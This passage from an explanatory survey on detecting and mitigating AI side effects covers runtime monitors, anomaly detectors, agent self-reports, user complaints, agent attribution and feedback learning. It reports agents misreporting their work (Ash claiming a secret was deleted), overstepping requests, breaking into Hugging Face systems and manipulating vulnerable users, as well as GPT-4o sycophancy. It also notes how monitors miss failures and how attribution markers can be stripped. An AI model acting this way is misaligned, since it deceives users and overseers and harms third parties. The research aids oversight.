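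Even a small trial can reveal a lot if its users look for faults. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six language-model agents on isolated virtual machines and gave them email accounts, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. They found that some agents obeyed strangers, and some responded to a brief request by starting a background process with no stopping condition.

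The researchers did not try to estimate how often such failures happen. They point out that a single example proves a weakness exists, whereas showing that a system is robust takes extensive evidence. A short trial with inquisitive testers is therefore a good way to find faults, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the system is robust.

### Monitoring each step

A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches a running system and raises an alarm or intervenes. It needs a record of what the system does and a way to tell good records from bad ones. The monitors in shields and takeover controllers check for states that an engineer has already marked as dangerous. Some newer monitors are language models that read an agent's record and judge whether something has gone wrong.

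In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor of this kind for teams of agents that pass work to one another, where one agent's mistake can spoil everything that follows. After every step, the monitor reads the record so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible. It looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction could have made a failed run succeed.

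The researchers collected about 2,300 runs on mathematics, coding and general research tasks. They kept successful runs only if the answer was right, every tool call was valid and each step made sense. To get failed runs with a known error, they inserted a mistake into a successful run and let the agents continue. They also used runs that had failed naturally, asking several language models to propose and check where the decisive error was. They trained the monitor first on pairs of records that differed only in the decisive step, then with rewards for naming the right step and agent.

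On runs kept out of training, the monitor raised false alarms in 2.4 per cent of the good runs and found the exact step in 59.5 per cent of the bad ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, raised false alarms in 43.2 per cent of the good runs and found the exact step in 54.0 per cent of the bad ones. The new monitor also found the right step in 57.7 per cent of a separate set of failures from other agent systems.

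However, failures were far more common in these tests than a rare side effect would be in use. Suppose an effect occurs in 1 run in 10,000, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of cases and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless runs. This is what happens in a million runs:

| | Runs | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

About one alarm in 112 is real. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 840 hours, or more than nine hours for each real case. This estimate does not account for people's attention fading when most alarms are false.

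For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent. Passing every alarm to a second monitor with the same error rates would instead leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, but only if the two monitors make independent mistakes, which is doubtful for language models that learned from similar text.

For an equally rare failure, AgentForesight's rates would produce about 60 correctly located errors and 24,000 false alarms per million runs. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agents repeat a step, but not if it wakes an engineer.

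A bigger problem for detecting side effects is that AgentForesight defines a decisive error as one that makes the task fail. A run that completes its task but harms a bystander can therefore count as a good run, as the puddle car's journeys would. A monitor could learn to detect splashing from labelled examples, but only after somebody had noticed the splashing.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

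A monitor can also work without any definition of harm, by learning from records of normal operation and raising an alarm when something departs from them. Suppose a delivery robot usually uses between 40 and 60 watt-hours per trip. A reading of 85 triggers an alarm, but the cause could be harmless, such as a new customer at the top of a hill, or harmful, such as a bicycle that the robot is dragging.

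In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) measured how well a monitor like this detects real failures. AI agents wrote programs for five tasks and improved them over repeated runs until the programs scored well. The tasks were two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), a survival game (Craftax), adjusting the number of servers behind a simulated online service, and compiling daily reports from a set of apps (AppWorld).

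The researchers then froze the programs and changed their surroundings, for example by altering what an action did or delaying an observation. They used only changes that left the task possible, and they counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original score. A general monitor learned the usual ranges of many measurements from 20 normal runs of each program. The agents had also written checks into some of the programs. The table gives the results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

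| Task | Failures | Missed by the general monitor | Missed by the program's own checks | General monitor's alarms when the program still worked after a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest | 168 | 5% | 52% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 18% | 55% | 58% |
| Servers | 25 | 0% | 64% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 61% | 89% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the first three tasks, the general monitor missed few failures and rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed. But it also raised an alarm in more than half of the cases where something had changed and the program still worked, because it was detecting changes, many of which were harmless. In AppWorld it missed most failures because the changes affected details that it didn't record. Its perfect score in Craftax means little, since it raised an alarm on 68 per cent of the days when nothing had changed.

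A simpler rule was better at telling failures from harmless changes. It raised an alarm when a program's number of successes, such as rescued divers in Seaquest, fell below half the usual level. In the first three tasks, it missed 7 to 9 per cent of failures and raised an alarm for at most 11 per cent of the programs that still worked. The rule is effective because it measures the result people care about, but when a side effect is unpredicted, nobody is measuring that result yet.

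Monitors that learn what is normal also miss effects that were there from the beginning. If the car splashed people throughout the 20 reference runs, the monitor would learn splashing as normal and might raise an alarm when the splashing stopped.

### What the system reports about itself

A system's own reports can draw on details that nobody else has, but they can't cover what the system doesn't examine. For example, Cao and colleagues instructed agents to write down what each rule in a program relied on and to check it at every step. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one program checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm as rescues fell to zero.

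The agents could usually fix the failures that their checks had missed. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm. It also repaired all 37 such failures in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld.

The checks missed far fewer failures when they covered more. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics to the Seaquest checks reduced missed failures from 52 to 4 per cent. In another test, the researchers added a paragraph to the instructions saying that only a failed check would call the agent back. With this paragraph, new Codex programs missed 6 per cent of Seaquest failures instead of 69 per cent, and no AppWorld failures instead of 95 per cent. The instruction is not a general solution, because programs written by three open models still missed between 84 and 100 per cent of failures in AppWorld.

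Cao and colleagues also calculated how much missed failures would lower the score over ten days of Seaquest in which the surroundings changed before the fourth day. Without repairs, the programs achieved 35 per cent of their normal score. With one repair session, they achieved 46 per cent if the program's own checks had to trigger it and 81 per cent if the general monitor did. Even a perfect repairer would have added only one percentage point to the result with the program's own checks, because in most cases those checks did not trigger a repair.

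The exact percentages are uncertain because five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 failures across all the Seaquest programs, and few programs in the other tasks had checks. The study also covers only failures at the task itself. A side effect that leaves the score unchanged would probably be even harder for a program to report.

Agents that report in ordinary language can also describe results they haven't achieved. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its own email software and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the email still in the online mailbox, and he had to reinstall the software. In another case, Ash reported that it had deleted its record of a researcher. It had removed the names from its memory files,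 but it could still read the whole conversation in the current session.

False reports like these also occur in ordinary programming work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3 per cent of the unfaithful claims it examined as overstatements of success. In one database task, two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, although its code could skip some of the indexes the user had asked for. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now check their own models for such false claims.

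An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents that move around and handle objects, found that some reported success after making no progress. The models may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, and the test could not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the contents of the mailbox.

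### Complaints from users and outsiders

Complaints can reveal effects that nobody had listed, because people who complain have observed a change and judged it harmful. But to complain, a person has to notice the effect, connect it with the system, know whom to tell and take the trouble to tell them.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They used a language model to find places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed cases that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

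The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38.3 per cent of the cases, misreported its own work in 22.6 per cent and went beyond the request in 10.2 per cent. Tang and colleagues report that 90.5 per cent of the cases made extra work for the developers or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. That figure is less reliable than the others, because the model's damage ratings matched the experts' only 64 per cent of the time.

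The method misses cases where a developer silently rejected the agent's work or fixed it by hand. It also misses harm that the developer didn't notice, such as a security hole that nobody has used yet. It was unusually easy for these developers to complain, since they knew which system had caused the problem and could object in the same conversation.

A splashed pedestrian is in a much worse position. If one in 50 complains, the company will receive its first complaint after 50 splashes on average. That takes five days if its cars splash ten people a day, but almost a year if they splash one person a week. A legal duty to report incidents doesn't shorten this delay, because the company can't report a splash it doesn't know about.

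Complaints also miss harms that are small for each person but large in total. If a fleet of cautious cars adds ten seconds a day to the journeys of a million other drivers, few will notice, but together they lose almost 2,800 hours a day.

### Finding out whose agent it was

A complaint is useful only if it reaches somebody who can stop or change the system. A pedestrian can note a car's number plate, but a software agent may leave only an email address or some network traffic. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent attribution" for finding the operator responsible for an agent's behaviour.

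No one party has all the evidence. The victim sees what the agent did, but not which company's model it used or which customer was running it. The vendor, which hosts the model, has logs that link every use of the model to a customer account. But it can't see what the agent does elsewhere, and it can't easily pick out the right session.

In 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately found unusual activity in its evaluation. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

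Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect a victim's report to the vendor's logs. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body puts a marker, such as an invented reference number, into a message or web page that the agent will read, and records when the agent reads it. It then asks vendors to search their logs from a short period around that time for the marker. The vendor whose logs contain it can identify the account and warn the operator or suspend the agent, without disclosing other customers' sessions.

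In tests on conversations and simulated hacking tasks, the researchers recovered every reference code they had planted when nothing filtered the agent's input. But some agents summarise web pages or transcribe speech before passing the text to the model, which can remove or alter a code. For these agents, the researchers instead used combinations of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood, subject and way of speaking. They planted five in each conversation and counted a session as a match if at least three appeared. This method found 96.4 per cent of the marked conversations but also matched 1.5 per cent of the unmarked ones.

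As with monitors, false matches can outnumber real ones when the event is rare. If 10,000 other conversations take place during the search period, a 1.5 per cent error rate gives 150 false matches alongside the one real match. Planting nine features and requiring six for a match reduces the false matches to about 20, but finds only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. The vendor therefore needs to investigate the matches before it suspends anyone's account.

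The method works only if the agent uses a model hosted by a vendor that keeps logs and cooperates, and it is much less reliable against an operator who is trying to hide. When the researchers rewrote incoming messages to remove features that might serve as markers, the share of marked conversations found with the five-feature method fell from 96.4 to 19.2 per cent.

The agent also has to read the marker, so the authorised body must be able to contact the agent or predict where it will go next. If an agent deletes a stranger's files and then shuts down, it will never read a marker planted afterwards, so the victim has to rely on a slower investigation across several companies.

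## Learning what to avoid from human feedback

After the puddle car's operator receives a complaint about splashing, someone still has to change how the car drives. The designer could rewrite the car's objective, but would then have to retest the whole car. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed keeping the existing objective and adding a separate penalty that the car learns from feedback.

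### A learned penalty within a slack

The system first collects judgements about its actions, usually from people. It uses them to train a statistical model that predicts a penalty for any action in any state, including those nobody judged. It then makes a new plan that ranks doing the task well strictly above keeping the penalty low. It may sacrifice task performance to lower the penalty, but only up to a limit called the slack.

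Suppose the car can take three routes. The first takes 10 minutes and has a splashing penalty of 8, the second takes 11 minutes with a penalty of 3, and the third takes 13 minutes with no penalty.

| Slack | Routes allowed | Route chosen | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 minutes | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 minute | 10, 11 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 minutes | 10, 11, 13 | 13 | 0 |

The car could instead minimise time plus w times the penalty, an approach similar to the impact penalties described earlier. It would take the 10-minute route if w was below 0.2, the 13-minute route if w was above about 0.67, and the 11-minute route in between. The results are the same, but a passenger can more easily accept a three-minute delay than decide how many minutes avoiding a unit of splashing is worth.

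Because the order is strict, the car uses its slack for any reduction in penalty, however small. In the example, the first extra minute removes 5 units of penalty and the next two remove 3. If the 13-minute route had a penalty of 2.9, a car with a slack of 3 would still drive the extra two minutes to lower the penalty by 0.1. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

They also give a way to calculate the smallest slack that avoids the side effect. The system finds its best plan, then the best plan that uses no action causing the side effect. The slack is the difference between the two, here 13 − 10 = 3 minutes. If no such plan exists, the side effect is unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack. In their tests, the researchers used 15 per cent of the task's expected cost for these cases.

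The formal version applies the slack to each decision separately. If Q(s, a) is the best total task reward available after action a in state s, the system may choose a only if

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ,

where the maximum is over all actions a′, δ is the slack and γ is the discount factor on later rewards. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 3, each decision may give up at most 0.15. Even if every decision gives up that much, the discounted total is 0.15/0.05 = 3, so the system never exceeds its slack. However, this rule is stricter than comparing whole routes, because it forbids a single turn that costs one minute even when the total slack is three.

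Saisubramanian and colleagues say that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects because it prioritizes the task over avoiding them. It also needs a penalty for each separate action, so it can't enforce a limit on how often the car splashes.

The researchers tested the method on the puddle car and on a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. Learning from feedback reduced the side effects in both cases, but it worked less well when the researchers removed important features from the data. In one test, the car learned from its speed alone, without information about puddles or pedestrians.

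The earlier ten-move route has a total splashing penalty of 20, so such a car would learn an average penalty of 2 for every fast move. A slack of 3 lets it slow down three times, but it has no reason to do so at the three puddles. If it picks the moves at random, it removes 6 of the 20 units of penalty on average.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) compares seven feedback formats. Two are versions of approval and correction in which the person also states how severe the side effect is. The table shows how the system interprets the other five.

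| Format | What the person does | What the system concludes | What it can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects one action | That action is acceptable or unacceptable | How bad a rejected action is |
| Correction | Watches, interrupts and gives a better action | Only the better action is acceptable | Whether other actions were harmless too |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The chosen action is acceptable and the other isn't | Whether both were safe or both harmful |
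| Demonstration | Shows how to do the task | Its own action is unacceptable wherever it differs | Why the person acted differently |
| Gaze | Looks at the scene | Actions that lead towards where the person looks are acceptable | Why the person looked there |

The simulated car has eight possible actions, because it can move in four directions at two speeds. In a puddle, the four fast actions splash and the four slow ones don't. An approval gives the car one correct label. If a person instead corrects the car by telling it to go straight ahead slowly, the car labels that action acceptable and the other seven unacceptable. Five of these labels are correct, but the car wrongly rejects the other three slow actions, which makes it too cautious. Corrections needed the fewest samples in the tests by Saisubramanian and colleagues, but somebody has to watch the car constantly to give them.

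Rankings are noisier. In 12 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight actions, both actions are safe or both splash. The person picks at random from these pairs, so 43 per cent of the questions produce a wrong label. Over many questions, the person still picks a slow action in 79 per cent of its comparisons and a fast one in 21 per cent, so the car can learn the difference, but it needs more answers.

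Demonstrations are easier to give, but they provide no information about places the person didn't visit. They can also mislead the system, as when a driver turns off to buy petrol and the car learns that going straight on was harmful. Gaze can be misleading too, because people look at hazards as well as places they want to go.

Severity matters most when some harm is unavoidable. If a person rejects every splash, the car has no reason to splash an empty pavement rather than a pedestrian. Rejecting only severe splashes solves that problem, but the car then never learns to avoid mild ones.

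### Choosing where and how to ask

People have limited patience for questions, so Anand and Saisubramanian designed an algorithm that chooses which states to ask about and which format to use. It repeats this until it reaches its limit on questions.

The algorithm first groups similar states, such as dry grass and grass with puddles. It divides the first questions equally between the groups, then asks more about groups where the answers differed from its predictions. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q), where p is a label's probability according to the feedback and q is the probability the system predicted.

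Suppose a person says that driving over wet grass is harmful, and the system had given that label a probability of 0.1. The divergence is ln 10, or about 2.30. If the system had given the correct label for dry grass a probability of 0.9, the divergence there is 0.11. With just these two groups, 19 of the next 20 questions would be about wet grass and one about dry grass.

To choose a format f, the algorithm calculates a score for each one and picks the highest:

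score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f)·C(f)) + √(ln t / n(f)).

ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, C(f) is the effort it takes, t is the current round number and n(f) is how often the person has used the format. V(f) measures how much the system's predictions still differ from the feedback after learning from it. Anand and Saisubramanian call V(f) the information gain, but because the formula divides by it, the score favours formats whose feedback the system can reproduce well.

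Suppose that by the tenth round the person has given approvals eight times and corrections once. If approvals have ψ = 0.9, V = 0.9 and C = 1, and corrections have ψ = 0.6, V = 0.2 and C = 3, the first part of the score is 1 for both. The second part is 0.54 for approvals and 1.52 for corrections, because the system has tried corrections less often, so it asks for corrections.

After each round, the system trains a new model to predict whether an action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, which carry penalties of 0, 5 and 10 respectively. It adds the penalty to the task's cost, weighting the two equally. Unlike the earlier method, this one has no slack to limit how much task performance may decline.

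In four simulated worlds, the algorithm kept side effects about as low as the alternatives did, or lower. The alternatives included always using the lowest-cost format, always using the format the person was most likely to answer, and choosing states at random. The table compares the average cost of completing the task.

| World | Side effect | No learning | With the algorithm | Full knowledge of the penalties |
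| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | Damaged grass | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Room | Broken vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box pushing | Pushing an unwrapped box through a hazard zone | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Freeway (a video game) | A chicken hit by cars | 61,661 | 1,727 | 3,760 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that the algorithm doesn't substantially affect task performance. That is hard to accept for the room, where the cost rose by 75 per cent. In the city it rose by 36 per cent, though that estimate has a large standard error. Some increase was inevitable in both worlds because the robot couldn't avoid side effects completely. In Freeway, a collision sends the chicken back, so learning to avoid cars also made it faster.

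Combining feedback formats often helped, but the best order varied by task. When the system could request only a little feedback, asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better in the box-pushing task, while the opposite order worked better in the room task. This supports choosing formats during learning instead of fixing their order in advance.

The algorithm assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate when it arrives. It also assumes that the system knows how likely the person is to answer in each format, and that this likelihood doesn't change with time or place. The researchers simulated the answers in three of the worlds and used recorded play and eye movements in Freeway. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can choose good questions for an ideal teacher, but not how well it would work with a tired or distracted one.

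### Clues in the state of a room

A system can also learn from what people did before it arrived. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed the method mentioned earlier, in which a robot infers preferences from an intact vase. The robot considers different preferences θ that a resident, Alice, might have. For each, it adds up the probabilities of all the past events that could have led to the present state s₀, then chooses the preferences that make this state most likely:

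θ* = argmax ln Σ p(past, s₀ | θ), summed over all possible pasts.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time she could choose between two equally short paths, one of which would have broken the vase. If she didn't care about the vase and chose at random, the chance that it would still be intact is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If she cared and always avoided breaking it, the chance is 1, which is 32 times as high. The intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares, but only if she really had those opportunities to break it.

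Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. In one, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. When the robot was simply penalized for changing the room, it broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. When the robot used inferred preferences, it left the train alone, because Alice had kept the train intact while its position changed.

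The method can also recognise side effects that people want. In another world, one of two batteries had been used up and the train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so it used the remaining battery to power the train. A robot using relative reachability was penalised for using up a battery, so it let the train stop when its instructions didn't mention the train.

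Relative reachability did better than inferring Alice's preferences from what she had left intact when a vase stood far from any path she would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot inferring her preferences broke it. When that robot was uncertain where Alice had started, it avoided the vase because she might have passed it.

The robot can also misjudge Alice's preferences if it is wrong about how long she has lived in the room. If it assumes that she has had 100 steps to collect two apples, when she has had much less time, it infers that she hardly wants apples. The inferred preferences can conflict with the robot's instructions, because they tend to favour leaving things as they are.

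These worlds were small enough for the robot to consider every possible past, and the researchers told it how objects behaved. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced some of this knowledge with learned models that simulate human actions backwards. Their algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state. That makes the idea more practical, though the experiment tested copying a skill rather than avoiding damage.

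### Treating the objective as a clue

In inverse reward design, the system treats the objective that the designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the conditions the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes the designer chose an objective that leads to roughly the right behaviour in the training environment. The system then works out which other objectives would be consistent with that choice.

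Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) with a robot whose designer trained it on land containing grass, dirt and a target. The test environment also contained lava. Because the training land had no lava, the designer's objective provided almost no information about whether crossing it was good or bad. The robot avoided the lava by planning cautiously, even when the designer hadn't given it a way to label lava directly.

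One cautious rule from *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) is to choose the plan whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose each square of dirt is worth −1, and the robot believes each square of lava is equally likely to be worth 1, 0 or −4. A path over two squares of dirt and two of lava is then worth 0, −2 or −10, which averages −4. A detour over six squares of dirt is worth −6. A robot that maximises the average crosses the lava, whereas one that follows the cautious rule takes the detour.

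This method would help the puddle car if its designer had tested it only on dry roads. But if the tests included puddles and the designer overlooked the splashing, the method would treat the objective as evidence that splashing was acceptable. It can also make a system avoid harmless things just because they are new. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the method doesn't scale to large, complex settings.

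### Changing the surroundings instead

Sometimes it is easier to move the rug than to teach a robot about rugs. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, describe a method in which a person watches examples of what the system does and changes its surroundings to reduce the harm. The person chooses the change with the greatest value:

value = reduction in side-effect penalty − cost of the change.

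The system then plans again. If it can still do its task within its slack and the side effects have decreased, the person keeps the change. Otherwise the person tries another.

In one simulation, a robot receives a penalty of 5 for pushing a box across a rug. A person can prevent this by removing the rug, which deducts 0.4 per unit of the rug's area, or by covering it with a protective sheet, which deducts 0.2 per unit. If the robot would otherwise incur the penalty three times on a rug with an area of 10, removing the rug has a value of 15 − 4 = 11 and covering it has a value of 15 − 2 = 13, so the person should use the sheet. The robot doesn't know about the rug, so its route stays the same.

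After seeing at most five examples of the robot's behaviour, the simulated person could choose a change that prevented the side effects. Learning from feedback didn't prevent them, because the robot couldn't represent the type of floor and had no slack to take a longer route.

A change to the surroundings can also help many systems at once. In a simulation of cars on a road with potholes, filling a shallow pothole counts as a loss of 2 and spares each car a penalty of 2. Filling it is not worthwhile for one car, but for ten cars it prevents penalties totaling 20. The researchers tested up to 300 cars and found that the advantage of changing the road over giving feedback to each car grew with the number of cars.

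Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people on whether they would make such changes, and analysed 180 valid responses about household robots and 180 about self-driving cars. About 74 per cent were willing to put up a sheet to protect a surface from a cleaning robot that sprays water on the wall, and 92.5 per cent were willing to install a sensor that slows a car down for potholes. Of those willing to use the sheet, 64 per cent would pay $10 for it, or about 48 per cent of everyone surveyed about household robots. The sensor only loosely counts as a change to the surroundings, since it changes how the car drives.

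The survey measured what people said they would do, and they may do less in practice. It also covered only problems that affect the owner or passenger. If a car splashes a pedestrian, the pedestrian can't drain the road, and the car's owner has less reason to pay for drainage. Changes to the environment that help one robot may also hinder another, or the same robot when it starts a different task.

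### When feedback causes the harm

Feedback can create new side effects if it rewards the wrong behaviour. If only passengers rate the puddle car, and they give higher ratings to faster journeys, training on those ratings will encourage it to drive fast through puddles and splash pedestrians. The ratings accurately reflect what passengers like, but they don't include the effect on pedestrians.

People also judge performance against their expectations, as they did when rewarding and punishing robots in experiments cited by *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). A car that usually splashes ten people might therefore get praise for splashing only five. If the system treats that praise as an absolute score, it learns that splashing five people is good.

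When feedback is delayed, a system can apply it to the wrong action. Suppose the car makes a decision every second and a passenger presses a complaint button two seconds after a splash. If the car attributes the complaint to its latest action, it learns to avoid whatever it was doing on the dry road beyond the puddle, rather than the fast approach that caused the splash.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

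OpenAI adjusts its models partly through reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score a model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI decides how much weight to give each signal.

For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed other things, including how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

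Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w. Once w exceeds 0.4, training favours the flattering answer, even though neither signal has changed.

The update was meant to make the model more helpful, but it had side effects. According to OpenAI, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

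Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group and compare the results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk. It decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

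The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this problem because, like the new reward signal, they largely measured whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would likely do well in them. The expert testers' unease was more informative because it didn't depend on that measure.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring how people were using the model, it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the measured results looked good.

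Later research supports OpenAI's explanation that people can prefer answers that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. People who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated that advice higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for giving harmful advice.

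An average rating can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, an operator who checked 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Adding safety training and using other models to filter out harmful answers helped in some tests but led to subtler manipulation in others.

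## Controllers that adjust themselves compared with fixed ones

Retraining a system on people's judgements takes days or weeks, but if ice forms on a drone's propellers, the drone has to fly differently within seconds. Engineers can prepare for this with either a robust controller or an adaptive one. A robust controller has one fixed setting, chosen to work across a stated range of errors in the designer's model. An adaptive controller revises its settings from measurements while the system runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the aim of adaptive control as controlling uncertain systems in real time through adaptation and learning.

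Neither approach would stop the puddle car from splashing people, because both respond only to errors that a sensor measures. Adaptation can cause side effects of its own, because the controller's settings may move to values that nobody tested.

### One drone, two controllers

Let x be the angle, in degrees, by which a drone has tilted from level. The tilt changes according to

dx/dt = ax + u,

where u is the controller's correction. The number a, which the designer doesn't know, is the rate at which a tilt grows if nothing corrects it. The correction is u = −kx, where k is the gain, so dx/dt = (a − k)x. The tilt shrinks if k is greater than a and grows if k is smaller.

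A designer who is confident that a is at most 5 can fix k at 8. The tilt then shrinks at a rate of at least 3, and 95 per cent of it disappears within a second. But if a is really 9, a tilt of 0.01 degrees grows to 1 degree in 4.6 seconds and keeps growing.

The adaptive controller starts with k = 0 and raises the gain whenever it measures a tilt:

dk/dt = gx², with g positive.

While k is below a, the tilt grows, so the gain rises faster. Once k passes a, the tilt shrinks and the gain levels off. The quantity (k − a)² + gx² stays constant because its two terms change at the rates 2g(k − a)x² and −2g(k − a)x², which cancel. Therefore, neither k nor x can grow without limit, whatever the value of a.

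With a = 3, g = 16 and a starting tilt of 1 degree, the constant is 9 + 16 = 25. The tilt peaks at 1.25 degrees when k reaches 3, then shrinks towards zero as k approaches 3 + 5 = 8. With a = 9, the tilt peaks at about 2.5 degrees and the gain settles near 18.8. The adaptive controller succeeds where the fixed gain of 8 failed, though it allows a larger tilt first. It does not determine the value of a. When a = 3, any gain above 3 would have worked, and the final gain depends partly on the drone's starting tilt.

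### How noise drives the gain up

Real sensors are noisy. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees. The controller squares its readings, so positive and negative errors both raise the gain, and nothing lowers it. Even when the drone is almost level, the gain rises on average by at least 16 × 0.01² = 0.0016 per second.

A higher gain does no harm in the equations so far. But suppose each correction takes a twentieth of a second to work, and the designer left this delay out of the model. With a = 3, the drone then becomes unstable when k exceeds about 29.5, because each correction is so late and so strong that it tips the drone further the other way. Noise raises the gain from 8 to 29.5 in less than four hours. The growing swings then raise the gain faster, which makes the swings worse.

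The fixed controller has the same noisy sensor and delay, but its gain stays at 8. The noise makes the drone tremble slightly but does not make it unstable.

A designer could slow the drift by reducing g, but the controller would then respond more slowly to real changes. Suppose the gain has settled at 8, the tilt is 0.01 degrees, and damage suddenly raises a from 3 to 12. Ignoring the delay, the tilt reaches about 1 degree before the controller regains control. With g a hundred times larger, the tilt reaches only about 0.1 degrees, but noise can raise the gain from 8 to 29.5 in just over two minutes.

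### Rohrs's counterexamples

By 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, which roughly measures how many stages of lag lie between a command and its effect. Real machines have extra lags at high frequencies that designers leave out of their models or can't measure. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) tested what happens when the assumption is wrong.

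Their simulated system was

y = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229) · u,

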